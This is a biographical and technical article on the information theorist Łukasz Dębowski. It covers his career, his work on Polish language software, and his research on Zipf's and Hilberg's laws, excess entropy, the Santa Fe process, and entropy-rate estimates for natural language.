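# Łukasz Dębowski: career and work in information theory

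## Education, posts and the move from computational linguistics to information theory

Łukasz Dębowski is a Polish information theorist who studies the statistics of human language. He is an associate professor in the Statistical Analysis and Modeling Group at the Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IPI PAN) in Warsaw. Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how unpredictable data are and how far one can compress them. Dębowski applies it to random sequences with long memory, in which the distant past still helps to predict what comes next. His interest in such sequences began with written text. His homepage also lists statistical language models, power laws and quantitative linguistics among his interests. He came to this work from physics, after several years of writing software for the Polish language.

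### Degrees and posts

Dębowski received a master's degree in theoretical physics, with distinction, from the University of Warsaw in 1999, according to the *Autoreferat* (self-report) he wrote for his habilitation. In his thesis, written under Marek Napiórkowski, he used density functional theory, which describes particles through their density without tracking each one, to derive the phase transitions of single layers of gas on a crystal surface.

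In *On the Process of Becoming a Mathematician*, a talk about his own career, Dębowski (2024) recalled that he had avoided pure mathematics because he would not have known where to find new ideas. In physics, he liked explaining large-scale behaviour from small-scale rules. Napiórkowski wanted him to stay for a doctorate, but he preferred to follow his parallel interest in languages and their grammars.

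IPI PAN hired him as an assistant in June 2000. In 2005 he received his doctorate there, again with distinction, for a thesis on excess entropy, a measure of memory explained below, supervised by Jan Mielniczuk. The degree is in mathematical sciences, in the field of computer science, and his only other mathematics degree is his later habilitation. He learned much of the mathematics on the job, with difficulty, and in the 2024 talk he compared writing proofs to a mix of programming and legal drafting. Mielniczuk criticised his work and Jacek Koronacki, the institute's director, praised it, a combination he found stimulating.

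In December 2005 he became an *adiunkt*, roughly an assistant professor. From January 2008 to December 2009 he was a full-time postdoctoral researcher at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. He also did postdoctoral work at UNSW Sydney and later went to Japan as a visiting professor.

In Poland, a habilitation is a degree above the doctorate, which a scholar earns with a body of independent research. Its holders write "dr hab." before their names. *Ścieżka postępowania w sprawie nadania stopnia doktora habilitowanego* (2026), from the Academy's institute of catalysis and surface chemistry, describes the current route. The candidate applies to the national Council of Scientific Excellence, which has four weeks to check that the application is complete. The scientific council of the chosen institute then assesses its substance. At IBBE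 PAS, the Academy's biomedical engineering institute, each case involves a committee, reviewers and a final resolution of the scientific council. For his habilitation, Dębowski submitted four articles from 2010 to 2012 on random sequences whose neighbouring stretches share a fast-growing amount of information. His self-report also lists a book from 2013, so he wrote the report in that year or later. He received a permanent position after the degree.

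### Software for Polish

His first task at IPI PAN was to program a part-of-speech tagger for the first corpus of Polish, a large collection of text stored for study. A tagger is software that gives every word a grammatical label. A dictionary is enough to label most words, but some have more than one possible label. The Polish word *mam*, for example, can be a verb ("I have") or a noun in the genitive plural ("of mums"), and a tagger can tell which only from the neighbouring words.

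The computer science bibliography dblp dates his paper on the program, *Trigram morphosyntactic tagger for Polish*, to 2004. "Morphosyntactic" means that the labels record features such as case, number and gender as well as the part of speech. For each word, a textbook trigram tagger uses the probability of a label given the two labels before it and the probability of the word given that label. It multiplies these probabilities across the whole sentence and picks the sequence of labels with the highest product. In *dla mam* ("for mums"), for example, *mam* is a noun, though on its own the word is far more often a first-person verb. The tagger chooses the noun because a first-person verb almost never comes straight after a preposition, while a genitive noun very often follows *dla*.

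The probabilities are estimated by counting. Dębowski (2018) explained the method for words in *O statystycznym modelowaniu języka z elementami teorii informacji*, an introductory lecture on the statistical modelling of language. To estimate the probability of a word given the two before it, one divides the number of times all three occur in a row by the number of times the first two do. He pointed out that a person's active vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows a trillion triples, while the corpora of the time held about a billion words. Most triples therefore never occur in a corpus, and the method gives them a probability of zero or leaves it undefined. The usual solution is to combine the estimate from triples with the estimate from pairs, which is less specific but based on more data. Data is less scarce for a tagger because there are fewer labels than words, though Polish has many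 inflected forms and so needs a long list of labels too.

In 2002 Dębowski published a paper with Jan Hajič and Vladislav Kuboň, computational linguists in Prague, on adding a new language to an existing machine translation system. In 2004 he published a paper with Adam Przepiórkowski, Zygmunt Krynicki, Marcin Woliński, Daniel Janus and Piotr Bański on a search tool for corpora. Such a tool lets linguists search for grammatical patterns, such as every genitive noun after a given preposition, as well as for particular words. Their tool handled positional labels, which list several grammatical categories in a fixed order, and words whose label remains ambiguous.

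Dębowski continued his engineering work after he turned to theory as well. In 2009, when he had been writing about Zipf's law for seven years, he published a method for extracting verb valence (which complements a verb takes) from texts.

### Counting words

Dębowski (2023) described his change of field in *A Simplistic Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, a set of seminar slides. He had worked on tagging, he wrote, "but my heart was taken by power laws and information theory". A power law relates two quantities so that one varies as a fixed power of the other. The power laws that interested him concern words, and understanding them requires distinguishing tokens from types. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text. A type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs. "To be or not to be" has six tokens and four types.

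Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as a power of k. In the simplest version, frequency is inversely proportional to rank, so rank times frequency stays constant. The 2018 lecture gives figures from a corpus of modern Polish that show how rough this is. The most common word, *w* ("in"), occurs 14,767 times. *Jeśli* ("if"), at rank 211, occurs 213 times, for a product of 44,943, and the last word on the list, at rank 92,963, occurs once. From the first word to the last, the product grows about sixfold while the frequency falls by a factor of nearly fifteen thousand. That regularity is striking for something as messy as a corpus, though it would be poor for a law of nature.

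Under Heaps' law, also called Herdan's law, the number of types (different words) in a text grows as a power β, between 0 and 1, of the number of tokens (running words). If β were one half, a text four times as long would have twice as many different words. In *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), a review of his early results, Dębowski briefly derived this law from Zipf's. Suppose that a word's frequency is exactly proportional to its rank to the power −1/β, and that a text has V types. The rarest word has rank V and occurs once, so the most common word occurs V^(1/β) times. If the most common word also makes up a fixed share of the text, as "the" roughly does in English, then V^(1/β) is proportional to the number of tokens N, and V is proportional to N^β. Real texts follow both laws only loosely, and the β that best fits Heaps' law is smaller than the one that best fits Zipf's.

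In the 1950s the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot and the psychologist George Miller each noticed that a text made by striking letters and the space bar at random also obeys Zipf's law. The law alone is therefore no evidence that a text means anything. Dębowski wanted to show that this random-typing model misses something essential about human communication, so he needed a measurement that gives different results for random typing and human writing.

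### Shannon's plot, redrawn

Dębowski found his candidate in 2000, in papers by physicists who had taken up an idea of the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg.

A stationary process is a random sequence whose statistics are the same from any starting point, such as endless tosses of one coin. Entropy is the average unpredictability of a random quantity, measured in bits. It equals the average of the base-2 logarithm of each outcome's probability, weighted by that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

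The entropy rate, h, is the unpredictability per symbol that remains no matter how much earlier text one knows. It is one bit for fair coin tosses, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. It is zero for a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, with a coin toss deciding which digit comes first, because any one symbol determines all the others.

Excess entropy is the information that the whole past of a process gives about its whole future. Equivalently, it is the limit, as n grows, of the entropy of a block of n symbols minus n times the entropy rate h. Coin tosses have an excess entropy of zero. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has an excess entropy of one bit, because the past gives only one piece of information about the future, which digit comes next. So a process can be perfectly predictable and still have very little memory.

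Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to measure the entropy rate of English in 1951. He showed people part of a text, asked them to guess the next character, and estimated the entropy from how well they guessed. The better they guessed, the lower the estimate. His figure was about one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent.

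In 1990 Hilberg replotted Shannon's graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The dozen or so points lay close to a straight line, which on such axes represents a power law. Hilberg concluded that the entropy of a block of n characters grows roughly as the square root of n, and supposed that this holds for texts of any length. If so, 100 times as much text would have only 10 times as much entropy, and the entropy per character would fall below Shannon's one bit and approach zero as the text grew longer. A reader with unlimited earlier text could then predict the next letter with certainty.

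The data are too limited to support that conclusion. They stop at contexts of about 100 characters, and Dębowski noted in the review that Shannon's guessing method is imprecise for long contexts and that entropy estimates vary considerably between texts. He thought it unrealistic that language would be fully predictable in the limit, but added that "we may be wrong".

He therefore worked with a weaker statement, which he called the relaxed Hilberg conjecture. Under Hilberg's law in its usual form today, the entropy of a text of length n, minus hn, grows as n^β, where h is the entropy rate and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, this surplus doubles when the text becomes four times as long. The law allows any entropy rate, including zero. The rate does not affect how much information the two halves of a text of length 2n share. That information equals twice the entropy of one half, minus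 the entropy of the whole, so the terms in h cancel and the remainder grows as n^β. Hilberg's law is still a hypothesis for natural language.

If real texts behave as Hilberg supposed, the excess entropy of language is infinite, so language cannot be modelled as the output of a monkey typing at random. A monkey that strikes each key independently produces text with zero excess entropy. A random source with k internal states can carry at most log k bits from past to future, so no finite number of states is enough. Excess entropy would then be the measurement Dębowski had been looking for.

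In Prague, Dębowski went to a lecture by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, and tried to explain his ideas about Hilberg's hypothesis, but could not put them into words. He also wrote to other researchers abroad. One of them, the physicist James Crutchfield, invited him to spend a month at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico. There he came up with the Santa Fe process, a toy model of text meant to illustrate the hypothesis, which his 2023 slides date to 2002. He felt that the model worked but could not prove it, and he went home resolved to learn advanced probability. After the corpus was tagged, Hilberg's hypothesis became the subject of his doctoral research.

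### Books and students

Dębowski's first book, *Information Theory and Statistics* (2013), began as a text for a lecture course for students of applied mathematics, and each chapter ends with exercises. IPI PAN published it and distributes it free of charge. Its three parts cover Shannon's theory, mathematical statistics and Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Dębowski left out the transmission of messages over noisy channels, a standard topic in engineering textbooks, and included excess entropy, which he says no monograph had covered before.

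In 2021 Wiley published his book *Information Theory Meets Power Laws: Stochastic Processes and Language Models*. He had spent twenty years trying to connect the two subjects in its subtitle. Since 2024 he has also had a draft textbook, *A Short Course in Universal Coding*. A universal code compresses data from any stationary source down to the source's entropy rate without knowing its statistics beforehand. Language requires such a code because nobody can specify its true probabilities.

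He has supervised two doctoral students. Tomasz Steifer, whom Dariusz Kalociński co-supervised, defended in September 2020 with a thesis that the Institute of Fundamental Technological Research lists as *Computable prediction of infinite binary sequences with zero one loss*. It examines how well a computable procedure can guess the next digit of an infinite sequence when every wrong guess counts equally. The second student, Paweł Wieczyński, published a paper with Dębowski in 2025 on long-range dependence between words in texts.

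## Doctoral and habilitation work on long memory in random sequences

If Hilberg's law holds, language has infinite excess entropy. When Dębowski began his doctorate, mathematicians knew only scattered examples of random sequences with that property. His 2005 thesis studied excess entropy over different alphabets, the sets of values that the terms of a sequence can take.

Dębowski showed that a Gaussian process, a sequence of real numbers that follow a joint normal distribution, has finite excess entropy exactly when the sum of k·a_k² over all distances k is finite. Here a_k is the partial autocorrelation, the correlation between two terms k steps apart after accounting for the terms between them. If a_k falls as 1/k, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, so the excess entropy is infinite. If a_k falls as k^(−1.5), the sum converges and the excess entropy is finite. Number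 sequences with long memory are therefore easy to construct, but correlations are poorly suited to sequences of letters or words.

The thesis also shows that compression can overestimate how much information two halves of a text share. The estimate is the difference in length between compressing the halves separately and compressing them together. Dębowski proved that for any universal code and any ceiling C, this estimate stays below C for at most e^C ergodic sources (sources whose long-run frequencies are the same in every sample). But there are infinitely many biased coins, and all of them are ergodic with zero excess entropy. For almost every bias, then, the estimate grows past any ceiling even though the true value is zero.

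### Why finitely many states are too few

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. A trigram model of text is a Markov chain whose state is the last two words. In a hidden Markov model, the states also form a Markov chain, but at each step an observer sees only a symbol that depends on the current state.

In both cases, the past carries information about the future only through the current state. Dębowski's slides *Dyskretne procesy stacjonarne o nieskończonej entropii nadwyżkowej*, on processes with infinite excess entropy, give a two-line proof of the resulting bound. The visible past and future share no more information than the hidden past and future, because processing data never adds information. The hidden past and future share only the information that two consecutive states share, which is at most the entropy of one state and therefore at most log₂ k bits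 when there are k states.

A trigram model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible states, so it can carry at most 27 bits of information from past to future, however long the text. Under Hilberg's law, this information grows with the length of the text and eventually exceeds any such limit.

### The Santa Fe process

The model that Dębowski had brought home from New Mexico has no such ceiling. In a Santa Fe process, which machine-learning researchers later rediscovered, the token at position t is a pair:

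X_t = (K_t, Z_{K_t})

K_t is the index of the fact mentioned in token t, and Z_k is the value of fact k, either 0 or 1. Fair coin tosses fix all the values once, before the text begins. The sequence of K's is the narration and the list of Z's is the knowledge, and the two are independent. Suppose facts 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and 1, and the narration runs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
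|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact mentioned | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value stated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New bits of knowledge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first mention of each of the three facts gives new information about them. At the third token, a reader who is told that fact 1 is coming up already knows its value. Facts 1 and 2 appear in both halves of the text, so the halves share two bits.

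To get Hilberg's law, one makes the K's independent and gives fact k a probability proportional to k^(−1/β). With β = 0.5 the probability falls as k^(−2): fact 1 takes up 61% of the tokens, fact 2 takes 15%, and fact 10 only 0.6%. For long texts, the expected number of different facts in n tokens is close to

Γ(1−β) · (n/ζ(1/β))^β

where ζ(1/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one (about 1.645 here) and Γ is the gamma function (Γ(0.5) is about 1.77). That gives about 138 facts in 10,000 tokens and about 1,382 in a million. A hundred times as much text contains only ten times as many facts, because most of it repeats what the reader already knows.

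Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, calculated how much information two adjacent blocks of n tokens share. It equals the expected number of facts that both blocks mention, which is the sum of the expected numbers for each block minus the expected number for the two combined. In general, this is the formula above multiplied by 2 − 2^β. For blocks of 10,000 tokens, it is 138 + 138 − 195, or 81 bits. A hidden Markov model would need at least 2^81 states, about 2.4 × 10^24, to carry that much information.

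The memory accounts for very little of the text's information. Over 10,000 tokens, the facts take 138 bits, while the narration, which chooses the fact to mention next, takes about 23,600 bits, or 2.4 bits per token. But each choice is made independently, so the two halves of the text share only information about the facts. In Hilberg's law, the narration accounts for the term hn, and the knowledge accounts for the term that grows as n^β.

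Dębowski reads the process as a series of statements about one random object, in which statements about the same fact always agree. The mathematics is the same whether the facts are a state of the world that existed before the text or a heritage that writers invent along the way and then remember. He did not present the process as a realistic model of language. In his self-report he called the independence of the K's a far-reaching idealisation, since real writers do not pick their next subject at random, though he expected that the same growth could occur with dependent K's.

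### Strong non-ergodicity

The Santa Fe process is non-ergodic, which means that two infinitely long samples of it can have different long-run frequencies. For example, fact 1 can always have the value 0 in one sample and 1 in another. Dębowski (2017) explained the idea in *Praktyczne i teoretyczne problemy statystycznego modelowania języka naturalnego*, a conference lecture on problems in the statistical modelling of language, using the example of a book drawn at random from a library. The frequency of "bijection" or "fossil" in the book depends on its topic, and would even if the book were infinitely long. One fact that a reader can infer from the text separates two topics, and ten independent facts separate about a thousand.

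A process is *strongly* non-ergodic if it has infinitely many such facts. Formally, the facts are an infinite list of independent fair bits, each with a fixed method of reading it off the text. Wherever the reader starts, the method's probability of success must approach one as they read on, so every fact must recur throughout the text. A process with finitely many hidden states cannot satisfy this definition.

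Infinitely many facts are not enough for a power law. For example, if a coin's bias is picked at random between 0 and 1, the binary digits of the bias can serve as the facts, and a longer run of tosses reveals more of them. But a block of n tosses gives information about the bias only through the number of heads, which has n + 1 possible values, so two such blocks share at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For blocks of 10,000 tosses, that is about 13 bits, compared with 81 in the Santa Fe example.

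In Amsterdam, Dębowski introduced strong non-ergodicity under the name "uncountable description process", a name he later regretted. In *A general definition of conditional information and its application to ergodic decomposition*, Dębowski (2009) needed a definition of conditional information that also covers infinite collections of events. He later found out that Aaron Wyner had published an identical definition in 1978, along with some of the same theorems. The paper also gives a formula that splits excess entropy into the entropy of the topic and the average excess entropy that remains once the topic is known. In a Santa Fe process with independent K's, the second part is zero because the tokens are independent draws once all the facts are known.

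### Facts and words

The main result of the habilitation relates the number of these facts to the size of a text's vocabulary. Dębowski (2008) summed it up informally in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2011): if a text of length n repeatedly describes n^β independent facts, it contains at least about n^β/log n different words. This is a version of Heaps' law, derived from the assumption that texts describe facts in this way.

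Dębowski defined the words in this theorem through a grammar-based code rather than as the strings between spaces. Such a code compresses a text by replacing repeated strings with symbols and recording what each symbol stands for. His example is a four-line song built on the phrase "Good morning to you". One symbol stands for "Good morning", a second for the first plus "to", a third for the second plus "you" and a comma, and a fourth for the comma and space. A start symbol stands for the whole song, written with these symbols and a few leftover letters. These five symbols are the grammar's vocabulary. "Children" gets no symbol because it occurs only once, so a symbol for it would not shorten the grammar.

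The match with real words is therefore loose in a short text. Linguists had found a much closer match in long texts, even with the spaces removed, especially when each symbol has to stand directly for a string of letters. The theorem is true regardless of this finding, but its linguistic interest depends on it.

Its proof connects facts to words through shared information. When facts keep recurring in a text, its two halves share on the order of n^β bits of information. A good compressor therefore needs less space for the halves together than for the two separately. The space saved comes from grammar rules that both halves use. Copying all the rules is enough to split the joint grammar into one for each half, so the space saved is at most the number of rules times the length of the longest string that a rule stands for. The shortest grammar uses every symbol except the start symbol at least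 twice, so that string is no longer than the longest repeat in the text. If the longest repeat grows only as log n, the number of rules must grow at least as fast as n^β/log n.

The bound on repeats also requires finite energy, which means that, whatever the text so far, the probability of any particular continuation of m characters must fall at least exponentially with m, so no long passage can be nearly certain. Any process with independent random noise added to it satisfies this condition, and Dębowski thought it reasonable for language. English seems to violate it, because people quote and reuse stock phrases. In later slides, Dębowski (2017) reported that the longest repeat in English text grows roughly as (log n)^3.1, compared with (log n)^1.15 when the characters are shuffled.

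The theorem is also weaker than the slogan in two ways. It assumes that the number of facts stays above a fixed multiple of n^β for every sufficiently large text length n, but concludes only that the vocabulary reaches a fixed multiple of n^β/log n for infinitely many n, with no limit on the gaps between them. It also concerns an average over possible texts, so a particular text may fall short. The first weakness comes from a lemma about functions that grow more slowly than n, which guarantees an inequality only for infinitely many n. Dębowski wrote that he had tried many times to strengthen the theorem and failed.

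The random-typing explanation of Zipf's law needs none of these premises, but it works only because it counts any string between two spaces as a word. Dębowski defines words as strings worth remembering, and his preliminary experiments found far more of them in natural language than in memoryless random text. Counting them therefore distinguishes natural language from random typing. It does not establish that the extra words come from facts, because the theorem shows that a text describing many facts must contain many words, but does not show the converse.

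### Changing facts and a finite alphabet

A Santa Fe process has infinitely many possible tokens, but the theorem requires a finite alphabet. Dębowski's 2010 paper on variable-length coding solved this problem by encoding each token with the digits 0, 1 and 2. The code writes the fact's number in binary without its leading 1, then the value, then a 2 to mark the end. Fact 5 (101 in binary) with value 1 becomes 0112, and the six tokens in the table become 12 002 12 112 12 002, without the spaces. Because codewords differ in length, the new sequence is no longer stationary, so he restored stationarity by averaging over starting positions.

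The coded process meets every premise of the theorem, so the premises are consistent. But his proof that the process has finite energy works only for β above about 0.77, which excludes the value of one half that Hilberg proposed for language.

In the original process facts never change, which suits the constants of physics but not geography or culture. In the 2012 paper on mixing processes, fact k therefore flips its value with probability p_k at each step. If every p_k lies strictly between 0 and 1, the process is mixing, meaning that events far enough apart are nearly independent, and no fact lasts for ever. The shared information can still grow as n^β, provided that a fact flips no more often than the text mentions it. With β = 0.5, the text mentions fact 10 about once in 165 tokens, so the fact may flip about that often. If rare facts flip much less often than they are mentioned, the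 shared information is the same in the limit as if no fact ever changed.

Power-law memory therefore does not require unchanging facts. The coded version of the process with changing facts is ergodic, so the theorem about facts does not apply to it. A companion theorem in the 2011 paper instead assumes growth in shared information and gives the same lower bound on vocabulary for finite-energy processes.

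### Infinite memory from simple rules

The last habilitation paper, also from 2012, gave reason to doubt that such memory is a sign of anything profound. A hidden Markov process can have infinite excess entropy if it has infinitely many states, and Nicholas Travers and James Crutchfield had already built examples. Dębowski looked for simple examples in which the shared information grows as a power law.

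One of them repeatedly picks a whole number at random and writes it in binary with a 2 in place of the first digit, followed by a row of 3s and then the remaining digits again. For example, the number 5 produces 201333301. If the sequence is cut within the row of 3s, the part before the cut determines the repeated digits after it.

The power law comes from the distribution of the numbers the process picks. Very large numbers are so common that the chance of being inside one with more than m binary digits falls only as m^(1−α), where α is a parameter between 1 and 2. Such a number can carry about m bits across the cut, so the average number of bits carried grows as m^(2−α). With α = 1.5, this is the square-root growth Hilberg had supposed for language, although the process only copies random digits.

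Physicists had treated power-law growth of shared information as characteristic of complex systems. In his self-report, Dębowski concluded that infinite excess entropy is at most one of several necessary conditions for complexity. He left the others to future research and suspected they depend on the system.

### The case against finite-state models

Dębowski returned to the theorem in two later papers in the journal *Entropy*, *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2018) and *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models Through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge* (2021). Roughly, a process is perigraphic if the number of fixed facts a reader can infer from a text it generates grows as a power of the text's length.

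His lecture of December 2017 contains a revised theorem that no longer assumes finite energy. It defines words using PPM (Prediction by Partial Matching), a compression method that predicts each character from the few before it. The vocabulary consists of the different strings in the text whose length equals the context length that compresses the text best. Dębowski proved that the exponent at which facts accumulate is at most the exponent of shared information, which is at most the exponent of the sum of the vocabulary size and the context length. The revised theorem is less precise because comparing exponents ignores constants and logarithms.

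For a Markov chain in which each character depends only on the previous k, the best context length never settles above k, so the vocabulary stops growing as a power of the text's length. In Shakespeare's plays, the vocabulary appears to keep growing this way. Dębowski wrote that the power law "probably" holds and inferred that language is not a Markov process. He was more careful about strong non-ergodicity and wrote only that one cannot rule it out, since a large vocabulary allows for many facts but does not prove that they exist.

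The lecture also replaces random facts with a single fixed sequence of bits that no short program can print, because facts are random only to somebody who does not know them yet. A Santa Fe process with fixed facts and independent K's is ergodic and has no memory in the ordinary sense, but a reader still learns n^β bits from n symbols of it. The corresponding measure of shared information uses Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. Under this measure, finite-state models cannot match that growth by storing endless knowledge in the digits of their transition probabilities. Over a finite alphabet such a model has a fixed number of probabilities, and learning them from n symbols yields only on the order of log n bits.

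The refutation therefore holds only if the text comes from a stationary process over a finite alphabet and the information its halves share keeps growing as a power of n, however large n becomes. Deriving that growth from knowledge requires assuming that there are infinitely many independent, unchanging facts that a computable procedure can extract from the text. No finite library can meet that condition, and every estimate of β from real texts is limited to some finite length, at which a model with enough states could reproduce the same figures.

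## Collaborations and the measurement of real texts

Dębowski's theorems describe what would follow if the information that texts share kept growing. Finding out whether it does requires measuring real texts, which he did mostly with collaborators. He first studied repeated phrases alone. The result disturbed him and led to a larger project with two researchers in Japan.

### The longest repeated string

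Anyone can use a book to test the finite-energy condition from Dębowski's habilitation, because the condition limits the longest repeat to logarithmic growth with the length of the text. The two occurrences of a repeat may overlap, so the longest repeat in "banana" is "ana". Dębowski recalled in *Power Laws for Repetitions*, a chapter of his 2021 book, that he was looking for repeats to confirm his own hypothesis when he accidentally discovered faster than logarithmic growth.

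For *Maximal Repetitions in Written Texts* (2015), Dębowski measured the longest repeat in increasingly long opening stretches of 35 English, French and German texts from Project Gutenberg. For comparison, he generated random texts by drawing characters or words independently, with their English frequencies. The longest repeat in the real texts, 86 words from Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, comes from a table of contents that he had forgotten to delete. Nietzsche's *Also sprach Zarathustra* repeats a passage of 61 words, while the longest repeat in *Madame Bovary* has only seven.

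He fitted the lengths with a power of the logarithm, A(log n)^α. In the real texts, α was 2.6 to 2.7 for repeats measured in characters and about 2.1 for repeats measured in words. In the random texts it was 1.21 and 1.14, above the theoretical maximum of 1, and he had no definite explanation for this. His later papers round the result to the cube of the logarithm, which is closer to the fit for Shakespeare's collected plays (α = 3.14) than to the fit for the 35 texts as a group.

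Dębowski first explained the long repeats by a shortage of possible strings. If only about e^(k^β) different strings of length k can occur, a text with more positions than that must repeat one of them, so the longest repeat in a text of length n has length at least about (log n)^(1/β). Cubic growth would correspond to a β of one third. Such a shortage would also make the entropy rate zero, because the entropy of a string can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible strings. He called this the strong Hilberg conjecture and considered it partly corroborated. But long repeats don't imply such a shortage, and in *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015), a preprint from the same month, he wrote that it probably does not exist in natural language.

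Dębowski published the correction in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016). He proved that if the longest repeat in a text grows as a power α of the logarithm of the text's length, with α above 1, then the conditional Rényi entropy given a long past has a zero rate, rather than the Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy averages over all continuations of a text, whereas Rényi entropy of an order above 1 depends mainly on the most likely ones. At order 2, for example, it is minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities.

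Suppose a writer has a 1% chance of copying a known passage of 1,000 characters, and otherwise writes 1,000 characters with one bit of new information each. The Shannon entropy of those characters is about 990 bits, but their order-2 entropy is only about 13. If the chance of copying falls slowly enough as the passages get longer, the order-2 entropy per character approaches zero while the Shannon entropy per character stays near one bit. Long repeats therefore rule out finite energy, and with it typical hidden Markov models, but they do not determine the Shannon rate. The mathematician Paul Shields had already constructed processes with a positive Shannon rate and even faster-growing repeats.

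Dębowski later looked for a simpler bound that does not involve the past. In *Repetition and recurrence times* (2023), he withdrew a general version that had appeared in an earlier draft because it was erroneous. The version he could prove requires that the number of times a string occurs not fluctuate too much. Words in real texts come in bursts that violate this condition, and he wrote that he was "not fully satisfied" with the theorem.

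### Compressing twenty corpora

Dębowski studied the Shannon rate with Ryosuke Takahira of Kyushu University and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii, then at the University of Tokyo and now at Waseda University. Tanaka-Ishii studies the statistical laws of language and whether machine-generated text follows them. In his October 2016 talk *Large Scale Entropy Rate Estimation*, Dębowski said they aimed to show that the Shannon rate is positive even though the conditional Rényi rate is zero. Takahira and Tanaka-Ishii ran the experiments, which all three reported in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016).

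They used a compressor because no lossless code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of its input. If a program reduces a million characters to 1.5 million bits, the entropy rate should be no more than about 1.5 bits per character. Universal codes approach the entropy rate at very different speeds. For n fair coin tosses, the excess over the entropy rate falls as (log n)/n for PPM, the method from Dębowski's revised theorem, but only as 1/log n for the Lempel–Ziv method used in zip files. At a million tosses, (log n)/n is about 0.00001 and 1/log n is about 0.07. The three researchers chose 7-zip's PPM program, which also compressed the *Wall Street Journal* better than competing programs.

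They used fifteen large corpora, mainly of news, and five long literary works, in English, French, Russian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The largest corpus, from the *New York Times*, has 7.8 billion characters. The only Russian text is *The Brothers Karamazov*. For each corpus they compressed the first 64 characters, then the first 128, doubling the length each time. Changes of topic made the results for the large corpora oscillate, so they averaged the results over ten shuffles of the documents. For the *Wall Street Journal* this raised the estimated entropy rate by about 1%.

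The compression rate was still falling at the end of the data, so they fitted curves to estimate its limit for infinitely long text. The table compares the older power-law curve with their own, a stretched exponential. The entropy rates h are in bits per character.

| Curve for the compression rate | h, English | h, Chinese | β | Average fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A·n^(β−1) + h | 1.304 | 4.634 | 0.789 | 0.0113 |
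| exp(A·n^(β−1) + h′), with h = exp(h′) | 1.134 | 3.849 | 0.884 | 0.0084 |

The stretched exponential fitted better and gave entropy rates about 20% below the lowest observed compression rates. Chinese has a higher entropy rate because each character carries more information than a letter, and the rate for Chinese written in Roman letters was close to that for English.

Multiplying the first curve by n gives Hilberg's law, A·n^β + hn. Its β of 0.789 is close to the value of about 0.8 that Dębowski has quoted since. The second curve takes the same form for very long texts, so its β of 0.884 is another estimate of the same exponent. Both estimates are far above Hilberg's one half. If β is 0.8, a text a hundred times as long has about forty times the surplus entropy, compared with ten times if β is one half.

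The exponent varied little between languages. Takahira and colleagues interpreted h as the difficulty of predicting a text once one has learned how, and β as the difficulty of learning to predict it. They concluded that all languages are about equally hard to learn, which is a broad claim to base on one compressor. The PPM program uses at most the previous 32 characters as context, and shuffling the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* hardly changed the curve for long texts. So β mostly reflects how quickly the program learns recurring strings, rather than how one paragraph follows from another. The shuffling result is compatible with the Santa Fe process with independent K's, whose tokens can also be shuffled without changing their statistics. The three researchers accepted that the fitted decay is a joint property of language and the PPM code.

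### Extrapolating to infinite length

Compression gives only an upper bound on the entropy rate, so it cannot by itself show that the rate is above zero. The evidence for a positive rate comes from the fitted curve. On the *New York Times* corpus, the compressor reached 1.599 bits per character, and the curve approaches a limit of 1.342. With β at 0.884, halving the gap between these two figures would take nearly 400 times as much text, or about three trillion characters.

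*Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited* (2016), a shorter conference paper, gives figures for each corpus that can be used to check the extrapolation. The researchers used software to turn the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* into Roman letters, a step that cannot add information. The compressed files are consistent with this, at about 500 million bits for the original and 458 million for the romanised text. At the rates extrapolated from the stretched exponential, however, the original would need only 276 million bits and the romanised text 413 million, so at least one of the two rates must be wrong. The power-law curve does no better, since its extrapolated rate for the romanised text (1.857 bits per character) is above the rate the compressor had already achieved (1.850).

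Takahira and colleagues argued for a positive rate because their estimates settled at around a billion characters. A zero rate would also require the logarithm of the compression rate to fall towards minus infinity, but on the plot they used to check this, the points bent slightly upwards at the largest sizes. They granted that a zero rate "cannot be completely excluded", but still wrote that the article disproves Hilberg's hypothesis. The evidence makes a zero rate unlikely but does not rule it out.

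Tanaka-Ishii has since questioned the power law too, in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), which used repeats of every length to estimate Rényi entropies of orders 2 to 4 in single books. The longer the books were, the more often a power of the logarithm of string length fitted the estimates better than a power of the length itself. That would mean the entropies grow more slowly than any power law. This does not directly contradict Hilberg's law, because the law concerns Shannon entropy and the fits did not separate out the linear term hn.

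Tanaka-Ishii also found that the exponent α for the longest repeat is only slightly above 2 in single texts, and suggested that estimates near 3 came partly from collections such as Shakespeare's complete works. Most of Dębowski's 35 texts were single works, so collections may not explain the whole difference.

### Other collaborations

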